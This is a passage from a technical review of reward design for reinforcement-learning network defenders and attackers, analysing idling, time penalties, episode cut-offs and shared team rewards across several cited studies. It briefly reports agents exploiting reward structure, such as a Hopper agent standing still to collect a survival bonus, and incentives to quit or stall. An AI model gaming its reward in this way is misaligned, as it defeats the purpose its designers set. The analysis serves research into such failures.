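Neither change mattered much. With the attacker moving first and no decoys, all 25 agents trained on the shifted sparse reward still found the best policy. Agents trained on the positive dense reward scored 1.49, compared with 1.57 for those trained on the negative one. The advantage therefore seems to come from rewarding only a clean network, regardless of the reward's sign.

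A second experiment shifted the sparse positive reward by several constants. At first the shifts had a large effect, which Bates and colleagues traced to the PPO software. It applies one shared limit to the updates of the policy and of the agent's value estimates. Adding a constant at every step made the values large, so correcting the estimates used up most of the limit and left little for improving the policy. After the researchers separated the two updates and adjusted some settings, at least 23 of 25 agents found the best policy with each shift, provided the turn order was fixed.

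### MiniCAGE: which machines does the defender save?

The results in MiniCAGE are more mixed. The table shows averages per 100-step episode for PPO agents facing B-line, except for the first two rows, which are ground truth scores per step.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
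| Score in the worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the Operational Server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Administrator access gained: Operational Server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Administrator access gained: enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Administrator access gained: user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |
| Removals and decoys | 22.9 | 17.8 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
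| Steps not accounted for | 10.8 | 7.0 | 41.5 | 5.4 |

(The last row is 100 minus the published action counts. It includes sleeping, monitoring and analysing.)

On the ground truth score, the sparse positive reward did better than the standard one by only 0.12 machines, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of cases, the standard reward did better by about one machine, which fits poorly with the paper's general claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies.

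Agents trained with the standard reward protected the Operational Server better, but enterprise hosts worse, than agents trained with the sparse positive reward. Against the standard-reward agents, the attacker disrupted the server about three times in 100 episodes, compared with 28, but gained administrator access to enterprise hosts 21.80 times per episode, compared with 1.31. Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse-reward agents because they mostly confined the attacker to user hosts, where it can do the least damage. They acknowledge that giving up enterprise hosts may be the best strategy if the Operational Server must be protected above all else, but they consider that untenable for a real network. An owner who cared mainly about keeping the plant running might prefer the standard-reward agents.

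The access counts measure how often the attacker got in, not how long it stayed. The paper's scores under the standard reward give a rough indication of how long it stayed. Agents trained on that reward lost about 99 points per episode, 86 of them from restores, which leaves about 13 for everything the attacker did. The attacker gained access to servers about 30 times, and each intrusion would have lost the defender a point if it had lasted to the end of a step, so more than half were probably undone within the step. The sparse positive agents lost about 137 points per episode, and at least 60 of those can't be explained by restores, so the rarer intrusions against them probably lasted much longer. These estimates assume that the published scores and action counts describe the same agents.

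Much of that loss seems to come from a minority of bad results. The median score of the sparse positive agents was −0.97 per step, better than the −1.09 of agents trained on the standard reward. Bates and colleagues attribute the poor average to disruptions of the Operational Server, but 0.28 disruptions per episode account for only 0.03 points per step, far less than the 0.40 gap between the average and the median.

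The restore counts match one prediction from the reward table. Agents trained on the standard reward used 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise hosts and 16 on user hosts, while agents trained on the sparse positive reward used 3 on enterprise hosts and 63 on user hosts.

Contrary to another prediction, the agents trained on the standard reward restored the most, even though it is the only reward that penalises restores. They can't have slept on more than about 5 steps in 100. Bates and colleagues present the sparse agents' lower count as sparing use of a costly action, but those agents still restored on two steps out of three.

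The agents in the 2023 study learned from the same standard reward and faced the same attacker, but they lost only 16 points per episode, so they can't have averaged more than about 16 restores per episode. They had a fixed decoy rule, different settings and three times as many training episodes. So the standard reward permits a much better and much less disruptive policy than the one the 2026 agents learned, and the MiniCAGE comparison is between sparse rewards and a weak example of what the standard reward can produce.

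The sparse negative agents had the most steps unaccounted for, 41.5, which they could have spent idling (sleeping) or analysing hosts and monitoring the network. Their only penalty was for disruption of the Operational Server, and they suffered more disruptions than any other group.

### Has anyone seen a trained defender idle?

A high share of null actions is not enough to show that an agent is idling. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) trained TERLA agents for the fourth CAGE competition, which has a larger network, five defending agents and episodes of 500 steps. A TERLA agent chooses a general instruction, such as re-imaging the most compromised host, and a fixed rule then picks the machine. These agents acted only 6–7% of the time, while ordinary PPO agents acted about a third of the time.

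The TERLA agents acted less often than ordinary PPO agents but defended at least as well. Separate TERLA agents for each part of the network scored −2773 and PPO agents scored −2825, a negligible difference given the variation between episodes. A single TERLA agent copied across the whole network scored −2048. Always sleeping scored −6650, so the few actions the TERLA agents took must have been well chosen. They learned this restraint even though their training reward did not explicitly penalize restoring.

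Low scores aren't a reliable sign of idling either. Dudman and Bull also trained PPO agents on the TERLA reward but without TERLA's rule for choosing targets. Those agents scored −6300, barely better than sleeping and worse than the −5150 of agents that acted at random. Yet they restored machines and blocked traffic more than ordinary PPO agents did, apparently to little benefit.

An agent that appears idle in the CAGE 4 competition's records may be partway through a longer action, such as a restore. Some actions take several steps, and the simulator discards any new order to an agent that is still busy. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the records show each discarded order as a Sleep.

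In the same audit, restore penalties make up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other CAGE 4 researchers most often use for comparison. The penalty is one point per restore, which implies nearly 80 restores per episode, so KEEP's agents were not simply sleeping.

The evidence of useless activity is more suggestive. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined two agents entered in CAGE 2. The defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two steps of the exploit, but certain important actions were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time. An ineffective action may be a sensible attempt that failed, or a precaution taken when there was no attacker activity. It counts as idling only if the agent chose it when a better action was available.

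None of these studies documents a trained defender that settled on sleeping when action would have helped. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most of the studies report scores or selected actions and leave out the null action, and their rewards mostly lack the features that most strongly favour waiting. Theses and competition write-ups may also describe failed training runs that papers omit.

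Direct evidence would have to show what the agent did on steps when the attacker controlled a machine, and how much better the result would have been if the agent had acted. A count of null actions over the whole episode combines those steps with the ones when the attacker controlled no machines.

### How reliable are the experiments?

Many studies in this field would be poor evidence about idling even if they reported it. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They looked for 11 methodological problems and found an average of 5.8 per paper. Two reviewers assessed each paper and initially agreed on 81.5% of their judgements.

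The most common problem was failing to show that training had converged, meaning that the agent's behaviour had settled. Of the 66 papers, 28 did not show this and 19 showed it only partially, a combined 71.2%. Without this evidence, an agent that looks passive may simply have stopped training too soon. In the review's own MiniCAGE experiment, agents with the software's default settings levelled off after 2 to 2.5 million steps, while agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving at that point.

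Variation between training runs was nearly as neglected. Thirty-eight papers ignored it and six dealt with it partially, together 66.7% of the papers. Whether an agent idles after a single run might be luck. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP's design three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the scores ranged from −317 to −190. The published agent had scored −194.

These percentages describe security research in general. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as those built for CAGE 4. It also doesn't publish its verdict on each paper. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis co-wrote the review, and their own experiments avoid both problems better than most, with 15 or 25 runs per setting and published training curves.

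The choice of attacker limits what even well-run experiments can show. When McFadden and colleagues trained MiniCAGE defenders against B-line alone, the defenders scored −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. The 2026 reward comparison used only B-line, so it can't show how much damage neglecting user hosts would do against Meander.

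## What does a time penalty teach an agent?

Designers often use a time penalty to discourage idling because an agent can't avoid it by waiting, as it can a penalty on actions. But the time penalty stops when the episode ends, so if the agent can end the episode early, by giving up or losing, the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

### Trying, waiting and giving up

Suppose an agent is trying to break into a machine. Each attempt takes one step, costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success pays R and ends the episode. After a failure the agent is back where it started, so the value V of trying until it succeeds satisfies

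V = pR − c + γ(1 − p)V

The first two terms are the average result of one attempt, and the last is the chance of failure times the value of starting again one step later. Solving for V gives

V = (pR − c) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any γ below 1, so V is positive only if pR is greater than c. If the null action carries no penalty, waiting forever is worth 0, so waiting is better whenever pR is below c. With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 1 per attempt, the agent does better to wait if each attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. A higher γ makes the agent more patient but doesn't change this choice, because γ affects the size of V but not its sign.

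If a time penalty of the same size replaces the action cost, trying is worth the same as before, but waiting forever is worth −c/(1 − γ). Trying is then better at any p above zero, because an attempt loses no more than a step of waiting does and has some chance of ending the penalties. This would be true even if success earned no reward.

If the agent can quit for 0 points, quitting beats trying whenever pR is below c, which is the same threshold as when waiting was free. The table shows the values for R = 100 and γ = 0.99.

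| | Keep trying, p = 0.5% | Keep trying, p = 2% | Wait forever | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action cost of 1 | −33.4 | +33.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Time penalty of 1 | −33.4 | +33.6 | −100 | 0 |
| Time penalty of 1, and 50 for quitting | −33.4 | +33.6 | −100 | −50 |

At p = 0.5%, trying is again the best choice if the quitting penalty is above 33.4. The designer seldom knows p, though, and some machines have no weakness the agent can exploit. The agent should stop on those machines, but a quitting penalty above 100 would keep it there indefinitely.

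Some rewards contain both kinds of charge. With an action cost c and a time penalty k, trying beats waiting when

p × (R + γk/(1 − γ)) > c

because success now also saves every later time penalty. At γ = 0.99, a time penalty of 1 has the same effect on this choice as 99 extra points for success. It lowers the break-even chance from 1% to about 0.5%.

The p in these formulas is the agent's current chance of success, so an untrained agent may learn to wait or quit before practice raises p.

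Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tested the extreme case in which R is 0 by training language-model agents with penalties for forbidden actions and no reward for completing the task. Task success fell to zero in every training run, a result they call the inaction trap. When the penalties were combined with a reward for success, the agents stayed active. On a set of command-line tasks, the penalised agents took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for agents without the penalty, and their harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7. But both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test is weak evidence about whether the penalty made success harder.

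Li and Shi advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. This is good advice where the agent can stop, but in a gym whose clock keeps running whatever the agent does, stopping doesn't avoid the penalty.

### Adding the same number to every step

A time penalty is one case of adding a constant b to the reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps, this adds

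b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or simply bT without discounting. If T is fixed, every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The constants that Bates and colleagues added to their Yawning Titan reward left the best policy unchanged for this reason.

If the agent can influence the episode length T, a negative per-step reward b encourages it to end the episode quickly, while a positive b encourages it to stall. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 9.6 points over 10 steps, 63.4 over 100 and 100 over an endless episode.

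For a defender, a quick end may mean defeat. Suppose the episode ends when the attacker captures most of the network, and a defender that holds out for 500 steps loses an average of 1 point per step. At γ = 0.99, those losses add up to a discounted return of −99.3. Surrendering immediately would avoid nearly all of them, so holding out is better only if defeat carries a comparable penalty. The 100 points that Acuto and colleagues deducted for a lost network would be just enough, but a defender that lost 2 points per step would still earn more by surrendering.

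*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports an example of stalling from robotics. Its PPO agents were trained on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should travel forward and receives a bonus for every step it stays up. One agent, trained without discounting and without information about the remaining time, learned to hold its position and collect the bonus. The bonus made standing still a safe fallback, but it was probably not the only cause, because training was also very unstable in that setting.

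### Running out of time

Many training episodes end only because time is up. Pardo and colleagues separate two situations that call for different treatment.

In the first case, the task really ends at the time limit, as in a competition with a fixed scoring period. The value of each state then depends on the time remaining. An agent that can't observe it can't tell an early visit to a state from a late one, so it learns an average of the two values.

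Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for 0 points or jump for 1 point. Jumping leads to a trap that loses 1 point on every remaining step, so the best plan is to jump on the last step. In an episode of three or more steps, an agent that can't tell how many steps remain can do no better than stay put throughout, so it idles because it lacks information.

A second example shows the opposite error. A small grid has a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite one. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying still, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that was told how much time remained learned to go to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise to stay still, which is the right choice under those rules. An agent that wasn't told kept losing points by moving towards goals it could no longer reach.

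The reason lies in how the agent estimates values. It used Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, in which the estimate for one cell draws on the estimate for the next. In this example, about a third of its visits to a cell that isn't next to a goal come on the last step, when a move earns −1 and nothing follows. The estimate for such a cell settles at

v = −1 + ⅔ × γ × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

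A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 31 for a cell two moves away, 20 at three moves and 12 at four. The last figure should be 0, because an agent can't make four moves in three steps.

In the second situation, the task continues and only the training episode stops. This describes a defender meant for a real network. Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the cut-off differently from a true ending. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate towards a target y:

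- at a true ending, y = r
- at a cut-off, and at every ordinary step, y = r + γv(s′)

Here v(s′) is the agent's own estimate of what would have followed, and using an estimate this way is called bootstrapping. With that one change, the agent on the grid learned to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere, including cells where the clock had made staying still the better choice.

The same correction can change which action scores better in CAGE 2, where an infected user host loses the defender 0.1 points per step and restoring the host loses 1. Suppose the episode stops after the current step. If the agent treats this as a true ending, leaving the host infected scores −0.1 and restoring it scores −1, so leaving it infected looks better by 0.9 points. If the agent instead bootstraps, and expects an infected host to lose 0.1 points per step indefinitely, that future loss is worth −10 at γ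 = 0.99. Leaving the host infected then scores −0.1 − 0.99 × 10 = −10, while restoring it still scores −1 if the host stays clean.

Cut-offs are especially misleading when combined with a time penalty. Suppose an agent loses 1 point every step until it reaches a goal. If it treats a cut-off as a true ending, being interrupted far from the goal looks as good as reaching it, because the penalties stop in both cases. Pardo and colleagues tested a grid task with this penalty and a limit of 200 steps. When the agent treated cut-offs as true endings, its performance worsened quickly as they enlarged its store of past experience. Bootstrapping at the cut-off made learning much faster, and the size of the store then made almost no difference.

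So short episodes need not produce short-sighted agents. A Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the cut-off, went on to hop for at least a million steps. Bootstrapping depends on reasonable estimates of v(s′), though, and an agent that always starts from the same state may never explore enough to form them. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest varying the starting states.

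A team preparing a defender for continuous use should bootstrap at the time limit, while one that only wants a high competition score should include the clock in the agent's observations and accept that the agent will neglect late infections.

### The malware investigator

Dunsin, Ghanem and colleagues (2024) used a time penalty to hurry an agent that examines a computer's memory for malware after an attack. They describe it in *A Novel Reinforcement Learning Model for Post-Incident Malware Investigations* and, at greater length, in *Reinforcement Learning for an Efficient and Effective Malware Investigation*. The investigation has 67 states, such as having captured the memory or identified the operating system, with up to ten actions in each.

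Two of their three reward schemes pay 4 points at the end of an episode. One of these deducts 0.04 for each earlier step and the other 0.1. (Both papers also give the larger penalty as 0.01 in one passage, but they call it the harsher one and the code uses 0.1.) Without discounting, a find after n penalised steps is worth

4 − 0.04n or 4 − 0.1n

The first expression turns negative after 100 steps and the second after 40. With discounting, this happens much sooner. At γ = 0.9, an example value from the longer paper, a find has negative value after about 23 steps with the smaller penalty and about 16 with the larger.

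A negative return encourages an agent to give up only if it can. Neither paper describes an action for abandoning an investigation, so an agent that has already used 50 steps can't improve its return by quitting. It still gets a higher return by finishing sooner.

A bigger concern is how the end of an episode is defined. According to Dunsin and colleagues, an episode ends when the agent either achieves its objective or fails, and the code awards the 4 points whenever the episode is over. If the code also treats a failed investigation as the end of an episode, the reward favours reaching any ending quickly, including a wrong one. It is unclear from the papers whether it does.

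The agent with the larger penalty took longer to converge and needed higher learning rates. Dunsin and colleagues attribute this to the penalty itself, but their test for convergence may also be a reason. It checks whether updates to the agent's estimates have fallen below a fixed threshold, and larger penalties tend to produce larger updates, which take longer to shrink to that size.

The two papers also report 94% accuracy, which is the share of states in which the agent's preferred action matched a list of ideal actions. Matching 63 out of 67 would give this figure. Elsewhere, the papers describe it as accuracy in identifying malware, which is a different quantity. Neither paper reports how often agents stalled or ended an investigation wrongly, so the study shows an effect on training speed but doesn't establish whether there was an effect on idling.

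### The penetration tester

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, trained PPO agents to break into virtual machines, each with a known vulnerability. An agent earned 1,000 points for compromising the machine and 100 for gathering information about it, such as its operating system or the services it ran. It lost 10 points for a wrong or illogical action. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps.

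The agents chose among scanning tools and exploits and could not choose to do nothing, so the 10-point penalty acted much like a time penalty on unproductive steps. It was also small enough that, without discounting, an agent that compromised the machine always ended with a positive total score. Even after 99 wrong actions, which lose 990 points, succeeding on the last step would leave the agent 10 points ahead.

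An untrained agent would do much worse on average. Suppose only one of 1,000 available actions works. A random choice then gains an average of 1 point from successes and loses almost 10 in penalties, for a net loss of about 9. A null action with no penalty would score much better. The agents had no such action, and they did learn to break in, although more slowly with 1,000 actions than with 100.

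The 100-point bonus could have caused more trouble than the penalty. If the agent could collect it repeatedly, ten scans would earn as much as a compromise, and an agent that scanned for all 100 steps would earn 10,000 points. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether repeated scans earned the bonus again, but the trained agents compromised machines, which suggests that they didn't.

The agents' scores offer slight evidence of harmless busywork. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on machines with the same vulnerability as the original ones but a different configuration, and ordinary PPO agents succeeded 44% of the time. If those agents almost always succeeded on the original machines and spent every failed run on 100 wrong actions, their average return should have dropped by about 1,100 points, but it dropped by 624. Some failed runs may have included many unpenalised steps, such as pointless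 scans, or earned extra information bonuses. The agents may also have done less well on the original machines than this estimate assumes. Counting the agents' actions would settle whether they did busywork.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the reward values are experts' subjective estimates and that no objective standard defines the best strategy. They did not vary the 10-point penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

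### Do time penalties help?

The best argument for a time penalty is that it shortens solutions. *VIKI-R* (2025), a study of models that plan the actions of several robots, compared training with and without a penalty for unnecessary steps. The penalty raised accuracy from 8% to 96% on difficult tasks like those in training, and from 7.1% to 46.8% on unfamiliar kinds of task. Without the penalty, plans were about two steps longer than the reference solutions, and adding it removed nearly all of the excess. The gain in accuracy probably reflects more than faster solutions, since a plan with extra steps may also count as wrong.

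In *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to guide Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs that a communication protocol is secure. The reward deducts 1 point for each proof step and also penalises computing time. Their system found shorter proofs than either Tamarin's standard search or the rules that human experts had written for it. But the system also used a different search method from Tamarin's, so the shorter proofs can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

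A time penalty also gives the agent information before its first success. If all its value estimates start at 0 and it loses 1 point per step, whatever it tries soon has a negative estimate, so it switches to actions it hasn't tried, which still look better. With a reward only at the goal, every estimate stays at 0 until the first success.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) illustrates this with MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The study tested whether returning the car to its starting point at random moments helps the agent find the goal. In a version with a larger valley, a penalty of 1 per step gave the agent a signal on every move, and finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty. Random resets made little difference in that version, and very frequent ones were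 slightly harmful.

This benefit depends on the algorithm. Some methods learn by comparing whole attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails and runs to the time limit, they all receive the same total penalty, and the agent learns nothing from comparing them. Li and Shi note more generally that an extra reward helps such methods only if it differs between attempts. A penalty for particular bad actions usually differs early in training, because only some attempts include those actions.

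A more selective penalty can also encourage exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two language-model agents trained identically, except that one received a penalty one-fortieth the size of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent made roughly 5 repeated invalid actions per episode, compared with 10 for the other agent. It also reached substantially more of the environment during training.

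Pressure to finish quickly worked less well in the one comparison that involves hacking. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a language model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, with and without a bonus for using fewer rounds. Early in training, agents with the bonus were the fastest, succeeding within five rounds in 80% of runs, compared with 67% for agents trained with a cost-based reward. By the end of training, agents with the bonus did worse on unfamiliar machines than agents without it. They succeeded in 75% of runs rather than 83% when the bonus was added to the plain reward, and in 79% rather than 87% when it was added to the cost-based one. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so either difference alone could be chance, but finding the same difference twice makes that less likely. All the agents still did well on their training machines, which suggests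 overfitting rather than learning to give up.

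## What changes when defenders share a reward and actions take several steps?

When a lone defender takes one-step actions, every reward follows a choice that it made and the simulator carried out. In CAGE Challenge 4, held in 2024, defenders share one reward, so an agent can lose points for a teammate's mistakes. Many actions also take several steps, so an agent can receive credit or blame for an action that it chose but the simulator never ran. Both problems can make acting look worse than it is.

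### CAGE Challenge 4

*CAGE Challenge 4*, published by TTCP, the five-country defence partnership that ran the competition, describes the network of a military base. Four blue agents guard one zone each, and a fifth guards the three zones of the headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, so the blue agents can never remove the attacker completely. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user hosts, and the numbers change between episodes.

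The team loses points when simulated users can't work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalties depend on the zone and the phase of the mission. In the second of three phases, the team loses 10 points when a user's work fails in one operational zone, and 1 or 2 points when it fails in the other defended zones. All five agents receive the same total.

| Blue action | Steps |
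|---|---|
| Sleep, monitor, block or allow traffic | 1 |
| Analyse a host, place a decoy | 2 |
| Remove the attacker | 3 |
| Restore a host | 5 |

An agent can't cancel an action once it has begun, and can't start another until it ends.

### The lazy agent

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem in teams that share a reward. After one agent learns something useful, the other agent's exploration lowers the team's reward, so it learns to stay passive. For example, suppose a two-player football team is rewarded for goals. The team scores less often when the weaker player shoots than when the stronger one does, so the weaker player stops shooting.

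The same thing could happen to two defenders. Suppose A and B can both respond to alerts on the same servers, and a correct response saves the team 10 points. A is already trained and responds correctly 80% of the time, while B does so with probability p. On 90% of alerts A is available, and B takes A's place by responding. On the other 10% A is occupied, and nobody responds unless B does. If B can't tell which case it faces, responding changes the team's reward, compared with staying passive, by an average of

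0.9 × (10p − 8) + 0.1 × 10p = 10p − 7.2

An untrained B is right 20% of the time and loses the team 5.2 points per response. If B were as good as A, each response would gain the team 0.8 points, so the best team has two active defenders. But responding only adds to the team's reward once B is right more than 72% of the time, and B gets no practice while it stays passive.

Rewarding B only for its own correct responses would remove B's incentive to be passive, since 10p is positive at any level of skill. But B would then keep taking alerts from A even if B never improved.

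CAGE 4 defenders can't take over each other's work in this way, because each can only restore machines in its own zones. They can still harm one another, for example by blocking traffic that users elsewhere need. A more direct problem is that losses in other zones add noise to the reward each agent learns from. If the points lost in five zones vary independently and by similar amounts, the shared reward has five times the variance of one zone's losses, so an agent needs about five times as much experience to detect the effect of its own actions. This noise slows learning but doesn't favour either acting or waiting.

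Sunehag and colleagues drew a similar distinction. In their experiment with one active and one lazy agent, a centralised learner chose both agents' actions together. Agents that learned separately suffered mainly from rewards caused by teammates they couldn't see. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), however, describes laziness as a common failure of separate learners too.

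### Dividing up the team's reward

Value decomposition, the remedy that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, learns a separate value estimate for each agent and requires the estimates to add up to the team's:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here h is what an agent has observed and done so far, and a is its action. Training adjusts both terms until their sum predicts the shared reward, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much of that reward each agent earned. Each agent then uses its own term to choose actions.

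Across seven two-agent tasks, with ten runs of each design, value decomposition clearly outperformed both centralised and separate learners. But in a task where the agents fetched objects through a single narrow corridor, laziness persisted until the two agents shared one neural network, so that whatever one learned was available to both. Sharing a network worked badly in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's. CAGE 4 has a similar imbalance during its missions.

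*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) kept the shared reward in CAGE 4 but gave each agent its own critic, the part of the learner that estimates values. Each critic's inputs cover only its agent's part of the network, but teammates' losses still enter the reward and therefore the advantage. Even so, a version of this defender scored about −131 when Rice and colleagues tested it, so a shared reward doesn't prevent strong defence. The design also relied on expert rules and on dividing the job into subtasks, so the result can't be attributed to the separate critics alone.

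### Orders that never run

The simulator discards any action a busy agent chooses, without giving an error, and the observation format documented for competitors doesn't show whether an agent is busy. An agent that keeps choosing actions during a five-step restore therefore stores five experiences, four of them for actions that never ran. If the last of those actions was to analyse another host, the analysis appears to have caused the improvement that the restore brought.

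This can affect most of an agent's experience. If an agent chooses evenly among analysing, placing decoys, removing and restoring, its actions last three steps on average, so the simulator discards two of every three orders.

Rice and colleagues found that discarded restores also incur the usual 1-point penalty, a detail missing from the published reward tables. Suppose a restore saves 4 points, for a net gain of 3. An agent that doesn't know it is busy might order the restore on all five steps. It would then save 4 points but lose 5 in penalties, so a worthwhile action would score worse than sleeping.

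Penalties for discarded restores lower the score substantially in practice. The defender based on Singh and colleagues' design normally sends only Sleep while it is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that safeguard, the simulator carried out the same actions in all 100 test episodes, but the average score fell from −136 to −282. The 146 discarded restores per episode accounted for the entire drop.

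They also trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, in four pairs of runs, and applied the check to both groups when scoring them. The agents trained without it were ahead in every pair after 100 updates but behind in every pair from 200 onwards. At 400 updates they averaged −708, against −458 for those trained with it. They hadn't become idle, however. When tested without the check, they still sent 152 restores per episode to busy agents. So the false experience came with worse defence but not visible passivity, although four pairs of short runs are limited evidence.

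### Treating a long action as one decision

A semi-Markov decision process allows decisions to last different lengths of time. If an action lasts τ steps and ends in state s′, the agent stores one experience and updates its estimate towards

y = R + γ^τ × v(s′)

where R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with one term for each of the τ steps. The agent makes no choices while the action runs, and the action receives all the rewards that arrive before it ends. When τ = 1, this is the usual one-step target.

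The exponent matters. A simpler method adds up the rewards without discounting them and multiplies the next value by γ only once, however long the action took. Suppose a network loses 3 points per step whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.97, the value of every state is −3/(1 − 0.97) = −100. A restore that achieves nothing should have the same value as sleeping, apart from its 1-point charge:

| | Rewards during the action | Next value, discounted | Total |
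|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, 1 step | −3 | −97 | −100 |
| Restore, 5 steps, semi-Markov | −14.1 | −85.9 | −100 |
| Restore, 5 steps, simpler method | −15 | −97 | −112 |

The simpler method makes the restore look 12 points worse just because it takes longer. This error biases the agent toward short actions, including sleep, in a gym where every reward is a penalty, and would bias it toward long ones if the rewards were positive.

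KEEP's check stores no experience while an agent is busy. It credits the rewards from that period to the agent's next decision and discounts once per decision, so it is not a full semi-Markov treatment. Rice and colleagues left a version with correct credit and step-by-step discounting to future work, so their training comparison doesn't show how much that version would help.

### TERLA: waiting and local rewards

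Dudman and Bull addressed both problems when training their TERLA agents. Their "action waiting" withholds observations from an agent until its current action ends, so the agent can't issue orders that the simulator would discard. The agent still receives rewards while it waits. This makes each action a single decision, as in the semi-Markov treatment, but Dudman and Bull don't describe discounting by γ^τ. With their γ of 0.97, the value after a five-step restore should be discounted to 86% rather than 97%.

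They also replaced the shared reward during training with a local one, calculated separately for each agent's part of the network:

local reward = −(attacker sessions + unreliability of services)

A session is a foothold on a machine. Unreliability ranges from 0 for a service that works normally to 1 for one that is down, and it counts double on machines that control physical equipment.

It's unclear whether agents received this quantity itself or the change in it. The formula gives the current level, but the text describes the difference from the previous step. On the first reading, an agent loses 10 points if an attacker session lasts ten steps. On the second, it loses 1 point when the session appears and gets 1 point back when it ends. With a discount factor of 0.97, the net loss is then about 0.26 points, so the agent has much less incentive to act quickly.

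On either reading, the local reward doesn't measure whether users can reach the services they need. A service can be running while a firewall blocks everyone from using it. This omission is serious because most of the official reward depends on how the defenders' actions or inaction affect ordinary users, according to *Agents*, CAGE Challenge's tutorial for competitors. The local reward also doesn't account for the mission phase. Dudman and Bull scored the finished agents with the official shared reward.

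### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested action waiting and local rewards only together. "TERLA model" in the table includes the general instructions, the fixed targeting rules and a graph-based neural network.

| Defenders | Waiting and local rewards | TERLA model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sleep | – | – | −6650 | 1420 |
| PPO with both techniques | Yes | No | −6300 | 940 |
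| Random actions | – | – | −5150 | 1049 |
| Ordinary PPO | No | No | −2825 | 912 |
| Separate TERLA agents | Yes | Yes | −2773 | 917 |
| One TERLA agent, copied | Yes | Yes | −2048 | 799 |

Adding action waiting and local rewards to ordinary PPO worsened the score by 3,475 points. Dudman and Bull conclude that the techniques don't improve defence on their own. This is true of the two together, but waiting might have helped while the local reward did greater harm. The study tested only three of the eight possible combinations of waiting, local rewards and the TERLA model. Separating their effects would also require testing PPO agents with each technique alone, and TERLA agents with one or both removed.

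The local reward's main omission was a penalty for cutting users off from services. This omission also affected the two designs differently, because only the PPO agents could block traffic. The TERLA agents' better results may therefore reflect the removal of a harmful option as well as better targeting.

Copies of one agent placed across the network scored 725 points more than separate TERLA agents. Each group had 100 test episodes, so chance variation between episodes probably doesn't explain the gain, but Dudman and Bull don't report repeated training runs, so a lucky run could. The shared agent also learned from every part of the network at once. Both kinds of TERLA team acted on 6–7% of steps, so there is no sign that sharing helped by making a lazy teammate active.

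That low percentage could be misleading. If it counts only the steps on which an action began, the agents may have been busy for much longer, up to about a third of the episode, because their most common action, restore, takes five steps. The comparison with ordinary PPO agents is also uncertain, because those agents kept choosing actions while busy, and Dudman and Bull don't say whether they counted the discarded ones.

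TERLA, though restrained, was also far from the best available defence. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes KEEP's entry in the competition, which finished fifth and was the highest-placed entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules. KEEP scored about −191 in Rice and colleagues' tests, where an idle team scored −6593. The single TERLA agent avoided 69% of an idle team's losses, while KEEP avoided 97%.

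## How do slow environment resets distort learning?

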